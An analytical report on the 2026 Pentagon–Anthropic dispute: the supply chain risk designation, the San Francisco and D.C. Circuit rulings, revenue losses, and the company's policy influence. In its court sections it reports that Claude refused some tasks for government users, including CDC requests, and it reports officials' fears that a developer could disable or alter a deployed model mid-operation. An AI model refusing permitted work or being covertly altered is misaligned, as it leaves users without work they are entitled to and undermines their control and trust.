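Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, attended, and the government did not dispute her account of the meeting. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". But he said that other suppliers had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over the department. He did not suggest that Claude was unsafe. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from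 the department, the department's partners and every other agency, or he might use the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. These threats were hard to reconcile, since the first treated Anthropic as a danger to the military and the second treated it as essential.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, saying that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the department wanted.

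### The posts of 27 February

President Trump acted first, posting on Truth Social at 3:47 p.m. the next day. He called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" run by people who knew nothing of the real world, but did not mention effective altruism. He ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, except for the Pentagon and some other agencies, which got six months to phase it out.

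Hegseth posted a little over an hour later, using the term "effective altruism" once and then punning on it. He accused Anthropic and Amodei of duplicity and wrote that, "cloaked in the sanctimonious rhetoric of 'effective altruism,'" they had tried to strong-arm the military into submission. He called this cowardly "corporate virtue-signaling" that put "Silicon Valley ideology" above American lives. In the next paragraph he wrote that the terms of service of Anthropic's "defective altruism" would never outweigh the safety, readiness or lives of American troops. He then directed the department to make the designation and forbade any company that did business with the military to have "any commercial activity with Anthropic". His lawyers later conceded that this ban had no legal basis.

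Hegseth used the word "cloaked" to present effective altruism as a disguise for what he called Anthropic's "true objective", which was "to seize veto power" over the military's operational decisions. He had made the same complaint to Amodei in person three days earlier, apparently without mentioning the movement. The description of Anthropic's "rhetoric" as effective altruist was also largely Hegseth's own. In the public statement Hegseth was answering, Amodei had defended the bans by appealing to democratic values and the limits of the technology, and Anthropic's leaders have generally avoided the effective-altruist name.

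In its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026), issued the same day, Anthropic complained that neither the department nor the White House had contacted it directly, and described the dispute as one about two narrow exceptions. Other agencies were already carrying out Trump's order. The government's personnel office blocked Claude immediately, and State Department staff were told, on the president's authority, to cancel "everything with Anthropic ASAP".

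### The reasons in the internal memorandum

The formal decision came after the announcement. Michael wrote a four-page memorandum on Monday 2 March, the first working day after the posts. Hegseth signed the determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received the notice on 4 March. The department's chief information officer then ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from all department systems within 180 days. The San Francisco court dated that order to 5 March, while the appeals court in Washington dated it to 6 March, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

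Michael argued that the risk from Anthropic had grown during the negotiations. It rose when the company insisted on terms stricter than the law, and again when it asked for what he called an approval role in operational decisions. He wrote that it rose further when Anthropic used the talks for its own public relations and behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press", and then when someone in its leadership questioned the use of Claude in an active military operation. He also feared that Anthropic could disable or alter the model during a battle, leaving the department relying on "a black box controlled by a hostile party".

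The passages the court quoted from this memorandum don't mention effective altruism, though the rest of its four pages might. Judge Rita Lin, who wrote the San Francisco ruling, was looking for hostility to Anthropic's ideas and quoted Hegseth's remark about effective altruism as evidence of it. If Michael had written something similar, she would very probably have quoted that too.

Michael had a legal reason to leave ideology out of the memorandum. He was justifying a designation that Hegseth had already announced, under a law about sabotage, and attacking the company's philosophy would not have helped. The omission is therefore only moderate evidence that officials didn't care about effective altruism. Michael's private emails to Amodei are better evidence, because he wrote them before anyone needed a legal justification. Lin described the two men as arguing about the bans and exchanging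 draft contract language in a respectful tone.

Several of Michael's stated reasons also turned out to be weak:

- The "approval role" referred to a meeting in December 2025 at which, on his account, Anthropic said the department could call it in real time to ask for an exception to one of the bans.
- The questioning of a military operation was a remark by an unnamed Anthropic executive to a software vendor. Amodei had told the department, before the designation, that the company had no objection to that use.
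- Anthropic cannot reach, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and the department tests each new model before using it. Michael told the court on 17 March that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation. By 24 March he was arguing only that a future update might contain something harmful.

On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the determination, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." He is unlikely to have written that if he thought Amodei was a saboteur.

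### Two laws, two courts

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws, and the challenges went to different courts. A 2010 law lets the Pentagon exclude suppliers from its national security systems when an adversary might use those suppliers for sabotage. A 2018 law gives federal agencies a broader power over the information technology they buy. Anthropic challenged both designations on 9 March.

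| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 2010 | 2018 |
| Whose interference counts | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | sabotage, "maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system | sabotage, "maliciously introduce unwanted function", extract data, "or otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Warning to the supplier | not required by the law itself | required beforehand, unless national security is urgent |
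| Court | federal district court, here in San Francisco | only the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit |
| Result | unlawful, 27 August 2026 | lawful by 2–1, 25 September 2026 |

Lin suspended the measures before her on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims in August. The most important claim was that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. To win on that claim, Anthropic had to show that the Constitution protected what it had said, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government then had to prove it would have acted the same way without the speech.

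The government's lawyers argued that the department would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused the clause and kept quiet. Lin rejected this. The two bans had been in place for two years while the Pentagon cleared and praised the company, and nobody in government had mentioned a supply chain risk until the argument became public. Hegseth announced the punishment the day after Amodei's statement, and he and Michael complained about the company's public conduct. Lin concluded that officials had wanted to make an example of Anthropic for its "arrogance".

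Lin also held that the 2010 law didn't apply to Anthropic. She wrote that Congress had been worried about hidden sabotage by hostile actors, not a supplier arguing openly over its contract. She found that Hegseth had also broken the law's procedures. He gave no sign of having considered milder measures, and the risk assessment came from Michael, the department's negotiator, although the rules required one from the under-secretary for intelligence. But Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude.

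The D.C. Circuit was less sympathetic, and in April it refused to suspend the other designation while the case went on. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing the military's AI supply during a war.

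Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, upheld the exclusion in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). He noted that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude and trains it to follow a written "constitution" of principles, and he quoted Amodei's claim that this training gives Claude an "identity, character, values, and personality". The restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users. The disagreement over the military operation then left the department unsure whether Claude "would perform as needed and intended". Katsas considered this ample support for finding the kind of risk the 2018 law covers.

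He found that Anthropic had received due process because it was given prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the decision afterwards. On the free speech claim, he found that the department excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting more regulation of AI.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that she thought a company that is "honest and upfront" about enforcing its restrictions is not a supply chain risk under the 2018 law. When the court heard the case in May, she had said that she saw no evidence of maliciousness and that the designation was "a spectacular overreach by the department", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

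### Why the judges disagreed

Part of the disagreement comes from the wording of the laws. "Any person" is broader than "an adversary", so Katsas did not have to decide whether Anthropic was an enemy of the United States. But most of the conduct described in the 2018 law is hostile or secret. Henderson's reading fits the rest of that list better, because a company that writes its restrictions into a contract is not hiding anything. The America First Policy Institute, which filed the only outside brief on the government's side, argues the opposite in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. It says a supplier that can withhold or limit a critical technology creates a danger in wartime whether or not it means any harm. That is a good reason for the Pentagon to choose a different supplier, but a weaker reason to use a law about sabotage.

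The judges also drew different conclusions from similar facts. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Lin gave this little weight, because the agency had been using the ordinary commercial version and Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. Katsas treated such refusals as a warning. Lin's technical findings don't fully answer his concern, because a model can refuse a task as a result of training done long before anyone installed it. The Pentagon's tests should catch many such refusals, though probably not all.

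Unpredictability cannot explain why the department singled out Anthropic, however. Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box" at the May hearing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, but the government had conceded in San Francisco that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other such model. The remaining explanation is distrust of the company itself, which the government attributed to Anthropic's questions, its bans and its statements to the press.

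The two courts also reviewed different acts. Lin reviewed Trump's order to all agencies, Hegseth's ban on contractors and the Pentagon's formal designation. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only the exclusion from the department's own supply chain. Some of what Lin found most telling, such as the attempt to stop defence contractors from dealing with Anthropic even on civilian work, was therefore not part of the decision that Katsas upheld. The two rulings do conflict on the formal designations, though. Hegseth made both designations on 3 March, and the government defended each largely with Michael's memorandum.

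### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, either before the same three judges or before the full court. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argued that the ruling gave the secretary of war "virtually unchecked power" over every contractor, even without any sign of bad motive. It also said that Hegseth had skipped the warning Congress required, and that the decision conflicted with Supreme Court precedent and with Lin's ruling.

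Two writers for the legal publication Lawfare thought the request had merit. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary at key points when Congress had described the threats it had in mind. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted on 20 November that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, and they don't show how many similar requests the court turned down. The court had not announced a decision by 20 November.

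In the meantime both rulings stand. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reported in April, when the courts first split this way, that Anthropic could not hold Pentagon contracts and contractors could not use Claude in their work for the Pentagon. Other agencies could still buy Claude, and contractors could use it for all their other work.

### Was the refusal enough?

Anthropic's refusal to accept the any-lawful-use clause was enough to lose it the Pentagon's business. Hegseth had ordered the clause into every AI contract, told Amodei that no supplier would have a veto, and threatened the designation if Anthropic refused. Nobody has shown that he wanted to drop Anthropic before it resisted the clause. Michael was still trying to agree on wording after the designation, which suggests that the right contract language could still have repaired much of the damage.

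In court the government said it feared that Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever the contract allowed. Lin treated this as an admission that the company could not have saved itself by giving in. But the government's lawyers made that argument months later, to defend a decision already taken, so Hegseth's offer on 24 February is better evidence of what he intended at the time.

The refusal does not explain everything else that happened. The Pentagon could have just ended the agreement, and Amodei had offered to help it do so. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, points out that the department used a rarely invoked statute instead of the ordinary procurement channels. A dispute about autonomous weapons also does not give the Treasury a reason to stop using Claude for office work, or a company that makes aircraft parts a reason to stop using it for payroll.

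### Hostility to the company's views

Hostility explains that excess much better. Trump's post was mainly about politics and attacked the "Leftwing nut jobs" at Anthropic. Michael counted the company's statements to the press as part of the risk it posed, although criticising the government in public does not make a supplier any more able to sabotage a computer system.

Lin's argument from timing is less convincing than her argument from the breadth of the measures. Hegseth first threatened the designation on 24 February, two days before the statement that she thought had provoked the punishment. The threat followed weeks of press coverage, as she said, but it also followed months of failed negotiations, so the dates fit either explanation. The order to every agency and the ban on contractors are harder to explain without a wish to punish, because they did nothing to get the Pentagon the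 contract terms it wanted. They might have been meant to pressure Anthropic, but Trump said the government would never do business with the company again, which left it little reason to give way.

Katsas found that the department had not excluded Anthropic for speaking in support of regulation, but he was considering only the narrower exclusion. Resentment of the company may still have turned the end of one contract into a government-wide blacklisting.

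In a message to staff on 27 February, which *The Information* published a few days later, Amodei said the department disfavoured Anthropic because the company had not supported Trump, had backed AI regulation and had kept to its red lines. The court's summary of the message does not mention effective altruism among his reasons. Amodei was an interested party writing on a very bad day, and he also accused OpenAI, which had just announced its own Pentagon agreement, of "safety theater". However, he had negotiated with these officials for three months.

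### What the label added

Almost all the evidence for blaming the effective-altruism label comes from Hegseth's post. The post deserves some weight because he signed the determination and named effective altruism in the announcement itself. The term also helped him present a disagreement over two contract clauses as a clash between the military and a strange ideology. That may have made the measures easier to defend to supporters who would have had mixed feelings about the mass surveillance of Americans.

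But the label had not stopped the same department from signing the $200 million agreement in July 2025, when Hegseth was already secretary. Anthropic's formal ties to the movement were also closer then, since the head of the Centre for Effective Altruism was still a trustee. The changes since July were the department's demand for the clause, Anthropic's refusal and the public argument.

Hegseth also had plenty of other terms he could have used instead of "effective altruism". In the preceding weeks he had attacked "woke" AI and "utopian idealism", and the post itself contained "virtue-signaling" and "Silicon Valley ideology". Removing its two references to altruism would not have changed the accusation or the orders. Trump's post, which had the wider effect on the civilian agencies, did not use the term at all. When Hegseth celebrated the appeals court's ruling in September, he called Anthropic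 a supply chain risk but did not mention effective altruism, even though his department had been attacking the movement by name that month.

Effective altruism may have mattered more through the founders' ideas. Anthropic told the court that giving up the two bans "would erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". If the movement helped shape that purpose, it indirectly caused Anthropic to lose the contract, whether or not anyone used the label. But a company with no interest in effective altruism could refuse the same two uses. Amodei defended the bans by citing reliability and civil liberties, concerns that many people share. Anthropic's supporters in the D.C. Circuit included the American Civil Liberties Union, a group of Catholic moral theologians, retired military officers and 149 former judges, though some were probably more worried about the government's methods than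 about autonomous weapons.

Anthropic would therefore probably have lost its Pentagon work, and suffered most of the wider blacklisting, even if no one had ever connected it with effective altruism. The best reason to change that estimate would be a private message, written before 27 February, in which Hegseth or one of his advisers cited the movement as grounds for rejecting a compromise. The government offered only one document from that period to support the designation, a contractor's background report on Anthropic dated two days after the ultimatum. Lin found no evidence in it of the risks that Michael later described.

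## What did the Pentagon exclusion cost in revenue and customers?

The Pentagon's own orders were never a large part of Anthropic's business. The exclusion threatened much more revenue from companies that sell to the Pentagon and also buy Claude, because at first many of them didn't know whether they could keep doing both. In March 2026 Anthropic's executives told a court that the government's actions could cost the company billions of dollars that year. Between then and the end of October, its run-rate revenue more than quadrupled.

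### The government business before the ban

Anthropic announced its July 2025 deal with the Pentagon as a two-year prototype agreement "with a $200 million ceiling". The department would pay only for the work it ordered, which could come to far less than $200 million. At most, Anthropic could have earned an average of $100 million a year from the agreement, or about 0.7% of its run-rate revenue in February 2026 and about 0.12% of the October figure.

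Anthropic also reached the government by other routes. Defence and intelligence agencies first used Claude through Palantir, a software contractor, and other contractors built Claude into products they sold to the government. Civilian agencies could buy it through the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates for the whole government. The GSA's list of approved suppliers, the Multiple Award Schedule, lets agencies order without running a full competition of their own. PPC Land's *Judge blocks Pentagon from blacklisting Anthropic over AI safety stance* reports that the GSA took Anthropic off that list and ended its government-wide agreement on the day of Hegseth's post. A supplier removed from such a list loses current orders and an easy way to reach agencies that have never tried its product.

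Anthropic's public-sector business was small but growing quickly. According to The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales, harm reputation*, Thiyagu Ramasamy, the company's head of public sector, told the court that the run rate from public-sector customers had quadrupled between December 2025 and January 2026. He said Anthropic expected more than $500 million of annual recurring revenue (the yearly value of continuing sales) from them in 2026, and several billion dollars within five years. The $500 million equalled 3.6% of the whole company's run rate in February, but would have been about 0.6% by October because the rest of the business had grown so much.

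Anthropic said in its prospectus that contracts with government agencies made up less than 1% of its annual revenue, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026). One per cent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 would be $332 million. But Anthropic gave the percentage after the ban, and it apparently leaves out contractors who sell products built on Claude to the government, so it is a poor guide to how much government business Anthropic would have had without the dispute.

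### What the executives told the court

Ramasamy expected Anthropic to immediately lose more than $150 million a year from existing and expected Pentagon contracts. The July agreement could not have paid that much a year on average, so he must have been counting other Pentagon work too.

Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer, made two estimates of the loss, depending on how customers understood the government's orders. The Times of India's *Anthropic takes US government to court* quotes his declaration. If customers stopped using Claude only in their work for the Pentagon, hundreds of millions of dollars of 2026 revenue were at risk. If they thought that any dealings with Anthropic would endanger their government contracts, the company could lose 50% to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and others that depended on the Pentagon. After allowing for how likely each customer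 was to take the broader view, Rao said the total loss in 2026 could be "multiple billions of dollars". He also feared that losing customers would drive away investors, which would in turn drive away more customers.

Paul Smith, the chief commercial officer, described individual deals. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Sees Clients Step Back Following Government Ban* reports that Anthropic's lawyer added the example of the drug company at a hearing on 10 March.

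| Customer | What it did | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| A partner serving the Food and Drug Administration | switched to a rival's model | over $100 million of expected sales |
| Several financial institutions | let negotiations stall | about $180 million in all |
| An unnamed customer | paused a contract | $15 million |
| A financial technology company | halved its contract | from $10 million to $5 million |
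| A drug company | asked to end its contract ten months early | not stated |

More than 100 business customers had also contacted Anthropic to express what Smith called "deep fear, confusion and doubt".

The amounts in the table add up to about $300 million, but only $5 million of that was a definite cut to a signed contract. The largest items were sales Anthropic hoped to make, and some of the stalled negotiations may have resumed. Some of the contracts probably ran for more than a year. Although the sum was small, the financial technology company's decision is the best evidence of the ban's effect, because the customer said the Pentagon situation was its reason.

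The executives had an interest in making the damage look serious, because Anthropic had to show harm that money could not repair later in order to win an urgent order. Anthropic argued in its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) that it had no way to recover these losses from the government. However, the executives were testifying under oath. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California also treated it as undisputed that defence contractors had begun to reassess their reliance on Claude, and that many were looking to end it.

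### Why later revenue does not refute them

Anthropic's revenue run rate passed $19 billion in the days after the ban, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic nears $20 billion revenue run rate despite Pentagon feud*. By 6 April it was above $30 billion. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic taps Google and Broadcom for yet more AI chips* (2026) reports that the number of customers spending at least $1 million a year had grown from 500 to more than 1,000 since the end of February. The government's measures were in full force for most of that time, so new business far outweighed any customer losses.

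The spiral Rao described did not happen either. He had told the court that Anthropic had raised more than $60 billion in its history, and in May it raised another $65 billion in a single round.

This does not show that Rao exaggerated, because his larger estimate assumed that the government's actions would stand and that many customers would take the broadest view of them. Lin suspended most of the measures on 26 March, 17 days after Anthropic sued, so nobody can know what would have happened if they had stood. The government's lawyer had also told her that contractors would not lose their Pentagon work for using Claude elsewhere, according to the opinion reproduced in *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*.

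The size of any loss is also hard to infer from the growth figures, because demand for Claude's coding tools could easily have offset a $2 billion loss.

Rao's smaller estimate was tested more fairly, because the designation that Lin could not suspend stayed in force and the Pentagon stopped buying. By mid-June the department said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models, according to Fortune (2026). By the summer, Anthropic had therefore probably lost much of the $150 million a year that Ramasamy expected it to lose.

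### How the ban could reach other customers

Hegseth's post told military contractors to end all commercial activity with Anthropic, but the formal designation was much narrower. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) assured customers on 5 March that it covered the use of Claude only as "a direct part of" contracts with the department, and that the vast majority of customers were unaffected. Four days later, Rao warned the court of losses in the billions. Both statements could be true, because Amodei was describing what the law required and Rao what frightened customers might do. But Anthropic had a reason to emphasize the ban's limits when addressing customers and the potential losses when addressing the court.

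Even the narrow version gave contractors a lot of work, which Microsoft (2026) described in a brief supporting Anthropic. A contractor first had to search everything it supplied to the Pentagon for Anthropic's technology. It then had to remove what it found, which could mean rebuilding the product, and confirm that the modified product still met its contract. If no substitute was good enough, it had to ask the department for a waiver or a contract change. The department had given itself six months to switch, but contractors had no such period under the designation.

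Contractors were also unsure what the rules allowed. Microsoft said it was unclear whether a supplier could use Claude for tasks incidental to a Pentagon contract. The government's lawyer later accepted that a contractor could use Claude Code under an ordinary licence to write software for a national security system. That concession helped, but it covered only one of the two designations and came weeks after companies had started making decisions.

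A firm could have good reason to drop Claude even if it thought the law was on its side. Imagine a contractor that earns $500 million a year from the Pentagon and spends $2 million a year on Claude for its civilian work. If it sees even a 1% chance that keeping Claude will cost it a year of Pentagon business, the expected loss is

0.01 × $500 million = $5 million,

which is more than its entire Claude bill. Dropping Claude is then the sensible choice, unless switching to another model would be very expensive.

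Lawyers had similar reasons to be careful. Rao had seen several law firms suggest that Pentagon contractors might do best to reconsider their relationship with Anthropic. One such client alert, Willkie's *Anthropic Designated a Supply Chain Risk* (2026), noted that the scope of Hegseth's order was in dispute and that the episode had shown the risk of more aggressive action against contractors. If a lawyer wrongly tells a client to keep using Claude, the client might lose its biggest customer, whereas stopping unnecessarily would mean only some expense and inconvenience.

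Officials gave contractors more reason to worry. A major investor told Rao that the department had asked several of the investor's portfolio companies about their use of Claude. Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Casts Cloud of Doubt Over Anthropic’s AI Business*, thought the ban could legally apply only to a contractor's Pentagon work. But he added that officials "seem to be willing to try things that are overturned in the courts". A company can lose a year's orders before it wins such a case.

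### What contractors and cloud companies did

The decisions of Amazon, Google and Microsoft mattered most. All three do business with the Pentagon, and sales through their clouds make up a large part of Anthropic's revenue. If they had followed Hegseth's post literally, Anthropic would have lost its main sales partners and much of its computing capacity at once. Instead, all three said they would keep offering Claude for work unrelated to defence contracts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic sues the US government over its Pentagon blacklist*. This probably limited the damage more than anything except the injunction, because a customer such as a bank buying Claude through Amazon could see that Amazon's lawyers were not worried.

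The day after Anthropic sued, Microsoft also asked the court to pause the designation. Microsoft had money at stake because it had promised to invest in Anthropic and had built Claude into products it sold to the Pentagon, but it was also openly opposing an important customer. Even so, it warned that working with Anthropic would now carry extra risks and costs, including in commercial work that the designation still allowed.

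Other contractors were more cautious. One for which Anthropic had built custom applications said it might suspend the work or remove Claude from systems already in use. Trade associations representing government contractors told the court about "contracts terminated, partnerships frozen, workflows thrown into disarray", but the passage Lin quoted gives no numbers. The fear spread beyond defence, as shown by the partner that switched models for the Food and Drug Administration.

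Civilian agencies mostly reversed course after the injunction. The government reported on 6 April that it had restored access to Anthropic's products and told contractors to reinstate them, according to Mondaq's *Anthropic Blacklisting Blocked for Now*. Around the same time, according to news reports that Lin cited, NASA and the National Security Agency began deploying Mythos, a new Anthropic model with strong cybersecurity skills. The National Security Agency is part of the Department of War, so the exclusion was not complete even there. But restoring access does not bring back every user, and the State Department, for example, had already moved its chatbot to an OpenAI model.

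After the appeals court ruled in September, contractors who had waited for the courts to clear Anthropic had two conflicting rulings to interpret. In *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the technology trade association CCIA expected the uncertainty to affect other technology companies that sell to the military.

### The warnings in the prospectus

Nolan reports that Anthropic warned prospective shareholders in its prospectus that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends. Customers might delay their purchases, decide not to buy, or demand extra protection in their contracts. For example, they might ask for a right to cancel without penalty if the government acts against Anthropic again, or require Anthropic to pay for their move to another model. These terms would not reduce revenue immediately, but they would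 make it less secure and shift more of the cost of any future dispute with the government onto Anthropic.

In the prospectus, Anthropic also warned that it "may experience material revenue losses or business disruptions attributable to these events", according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Anthropic wrote this at least six months after the ban. Shareholders can sue a company that describes a loss as only possible when it has already happened, so Anthropic's lawyers presumably did not know of a loss big enough to matter to investors. Anthropic could still be losing $150 million a year from the Pentagon, which is a tiny share of revenue for a company of its size.

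Much of this language is routine. SpaceX, which is on much better terms with the administration, also warned investors that worse relations with government agencies could materially harm its business. Anthropic's warnings are more specific because it had already been through both the Pentagon dispute and an interruption in June, when export restrictions led it to temporarily switch off its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for every customer. Buyers who now ask for stronger contract terms may be thinking of that interruption as much as of the Pentagon, so the cost of the Pentagon dispute alone is harder to estimate.

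### New users after the refusal

The refusal also brought in customers. When OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement, ChatGPT uninstalls rose 295% in a day and Claude downloads rose 51% over the same weekend, according to figures from the research firm Sensor Tower reported by Quartz. Claude topped Apple's free app ranking at about the same time, according to Parameter's *Anthropic hits $20B revenue run rate amid Pentagon supply chain risk label*.

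Downloads of a free app don't produce revenue by themselves, but Quartz also cites an analysis of card payments by about 28 million American consumers. It found a sharp rise in new paying subscribers in the weeks between the first reports of the standoff and Amodei's statement on 26 February. Former users also returned in record numbers that month. These gains came before the ban itself, and Anthropic had released a strong new model, Opus 4.6, in early February, so the dispute can't explain all of them.

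The download figures cover one weekend and the card figures a few weeks, which is too short a time to show how many of the new users stayed. One can at least work out how many would have had to stay. If each extra subscriber pays $20 a month, or $240 a year, replacing the $150 million that Ramasamy expected to lose would take

$150 million ÷ $240 = 625,000 subscribers.

That is a lot of people to keep for a year because of one news story, but it is possible for an app that briefly led Apple's charts. Quartz attributes most of the company's growth to businesses anyway. Some of those businesses may have admired the refusal, but most of the customers who explained their positions to Anthropic's executives in March were frightened.

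### A range for the net cost in 2026

These figures allow a rough estimate of the revenue the exclusion cost Anthropic between the end of February and the end of 2026. The inputs are partly guesses, so the range is more useful than any single number in it.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost Pentagon work, including sales through contractors | $125 million | $300 million | $500 million |
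| Other lost sales | $20 million | $150 million | $1,070 million |
| Revenue from extra subscribers | $100 million | $50 million | none |
| Net cost | $45 million | $400 million | $1,570 million |
| Share of 2026 revenue | 0.1% | 0.7% | 2.9% |

The last row is based on assumed revenue of about $53.5 billion for the year, which is the $33.24 billion from the first nine months plus a final quarter at October's pace.

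The low estimate uses Ramasamy's figure of $150 million a year for ten months. It assumes that, among its other customers, Anthropic lost only the paused $15 million contract and half of the $10 million one, and that 500,000 extra subscribers stayed for all ten months. The middle estimate uses a moderate reading of Rao's "hundreds of millions" and assumes that half of the $300 million in Smith's examples never came back and that 250,000 extra subscribers stayed. The high estimate assumes that Anthropic lost all the public-sector revenue it had expected for the year and gained no lasting subscribers. It also assumes a loss of 2% of total revenue through other customers, which is more than three times the value of the deals Smith described.

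The middle estimate seems the most likely. The cloud companies kept offering Claude, the injunction came quickly, and Anthropic was adding customers at a record pace during the ban. A loss of several billion dollars is still possible, because such fast growth could hide it, but it would require many customers to have kept believing that any contact with Anthropic was dangerous after the government's own lawyer had said it wasn't. A small net gain is also possible if more of the new subscribers stayed than the low estimate assumes.

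The effective-altruism label likely accounts for only a small part of any of these sums, because Anthropic would probably have lost the Pentagon's business over the two contract terms anyway. The label could account for more of the fear among commercial customers if it helped turn a contract dispute into a wider campaign against the company. Even if it caused a quarter of the losses in the middle estimate, that would be about $110 million, or roughly half a day's revenue at October's pace.

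The cost could be much larger after 2026. Ramasamy expected the public-sector business to bring in several billion dollars a year within five years. Once a department builds a military system around one supplier's product, it often uses that system for a long time. If the exclusion lasts, Anthropic's competitors will supply those systems. A ruling in Anthropic's favour would let it compete for new contracts but would not oblige the Pentagon to choose Claude.

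## Has Anthropic lost influence over law and regulation?

Anthropic has been on bad terms with the White House for most of the time since 2025, yet American AI policy has moved towards several things the company asked for. The state law it supported is in force, and by summer 2026 federal officials were examining the most powerful models before their general release. Congress has not passed the binding law that Anthropic wants. The company's worst political loss outside the Pentagon was an export order in June 2026 that took its two best models off the market for nearly three weeks.

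### The state laws of 2025

In the spring of 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to ban states from passing AI laws for ten years, to spare developers a patchwork of local rules. Dario Amodei publicly opposed the ban. According to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*, he argued that AI was changing much too fast for a ten-year freeze, which could leave regulators with no active oversight. No federal law required developers to disclose their safety practices, and he asked Congress and the White House to create a national transparency standard instead. That summer, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the budget bill.

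Amodei got the result he wanted, but a vote that lopsided would have gone the same way without him. Many governors and state attorneys general, including Republicans, had also objected.

Anthropic had more influence in California. Its record there began with SB 1047, a safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Lansing (2026) writes in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* that the company publicly opposed the bill, while Leicht writes in *Anthropic Against Itself* that it was the only major industry player that didn't reject the bill outright. Both accounts are partly right. Anthropic asked for changes in July 2024, and after legislators made many of them, Amodei wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. A year later the company endorsed the weaker SB 53, which took effect in January 2026.

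Leicht thinks these positions damaged Anthropic in Washington. Much of the technology industry's right wing had organised against SB 1047, and Anthropic had not joined them. Its support for SB 53 then publicly tied it to Scott Wiener, the Democratic state senator behind both bills. But Leicht also points out that Anthropic gives such laws "industry cover", since opponents find it harder to dismiss a bill that a leading developer supports. The company's support therefore gained it influence in California but also made it enemies in Washington. Sriram Krishnan's remark about the "EA and AI safety lobby" in October 2025 was a complaint about this way of gaining influence through California.

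### How Washington came round to testing

In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the future of AI would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". He also suggested that companies asking for regulation might want to crush their future competitors, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. In November President Trump said that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard", and a month later he signed an executive order calling for a "minimally burdensome" national policy (Jung 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, and SB 53 took effect on schedule.

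Nextgov's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies* (2025) reports that Anthropic had also asked for a national standard in October 2025. Trump and Anthropic both wanted one set of rules, but Trump wanted the rules to be light and Anthropic wanted them to require disclosure.

The administration changed its mind about testing after Anthropic unveiled its cybersecurity model, Mythos, in April 2026, a reversal Cybersecurity Dive calls "a dramatic about-face". On 2 June Trump signed an order telling federal agencies to set up a voluntary framework for developers to give the government up to 30 days' early access to powerful models. Anthropic later disclosed that it had worked on the approach with two White House offices, the Treasury, the Commerce Department and national security agencies. It did so while the Pentagon was removing Claude from its systems,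 so the quarrel with Pete Hegseth had not stopped other parts of the government from working with the company.

Two days after the order, Reps. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill for comment (Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). Obernolte had looked for a Democratic partner for months. LawAI, a legal research group, reports that the announcement of Mythos's capabilities persuaded Trahan to join him.

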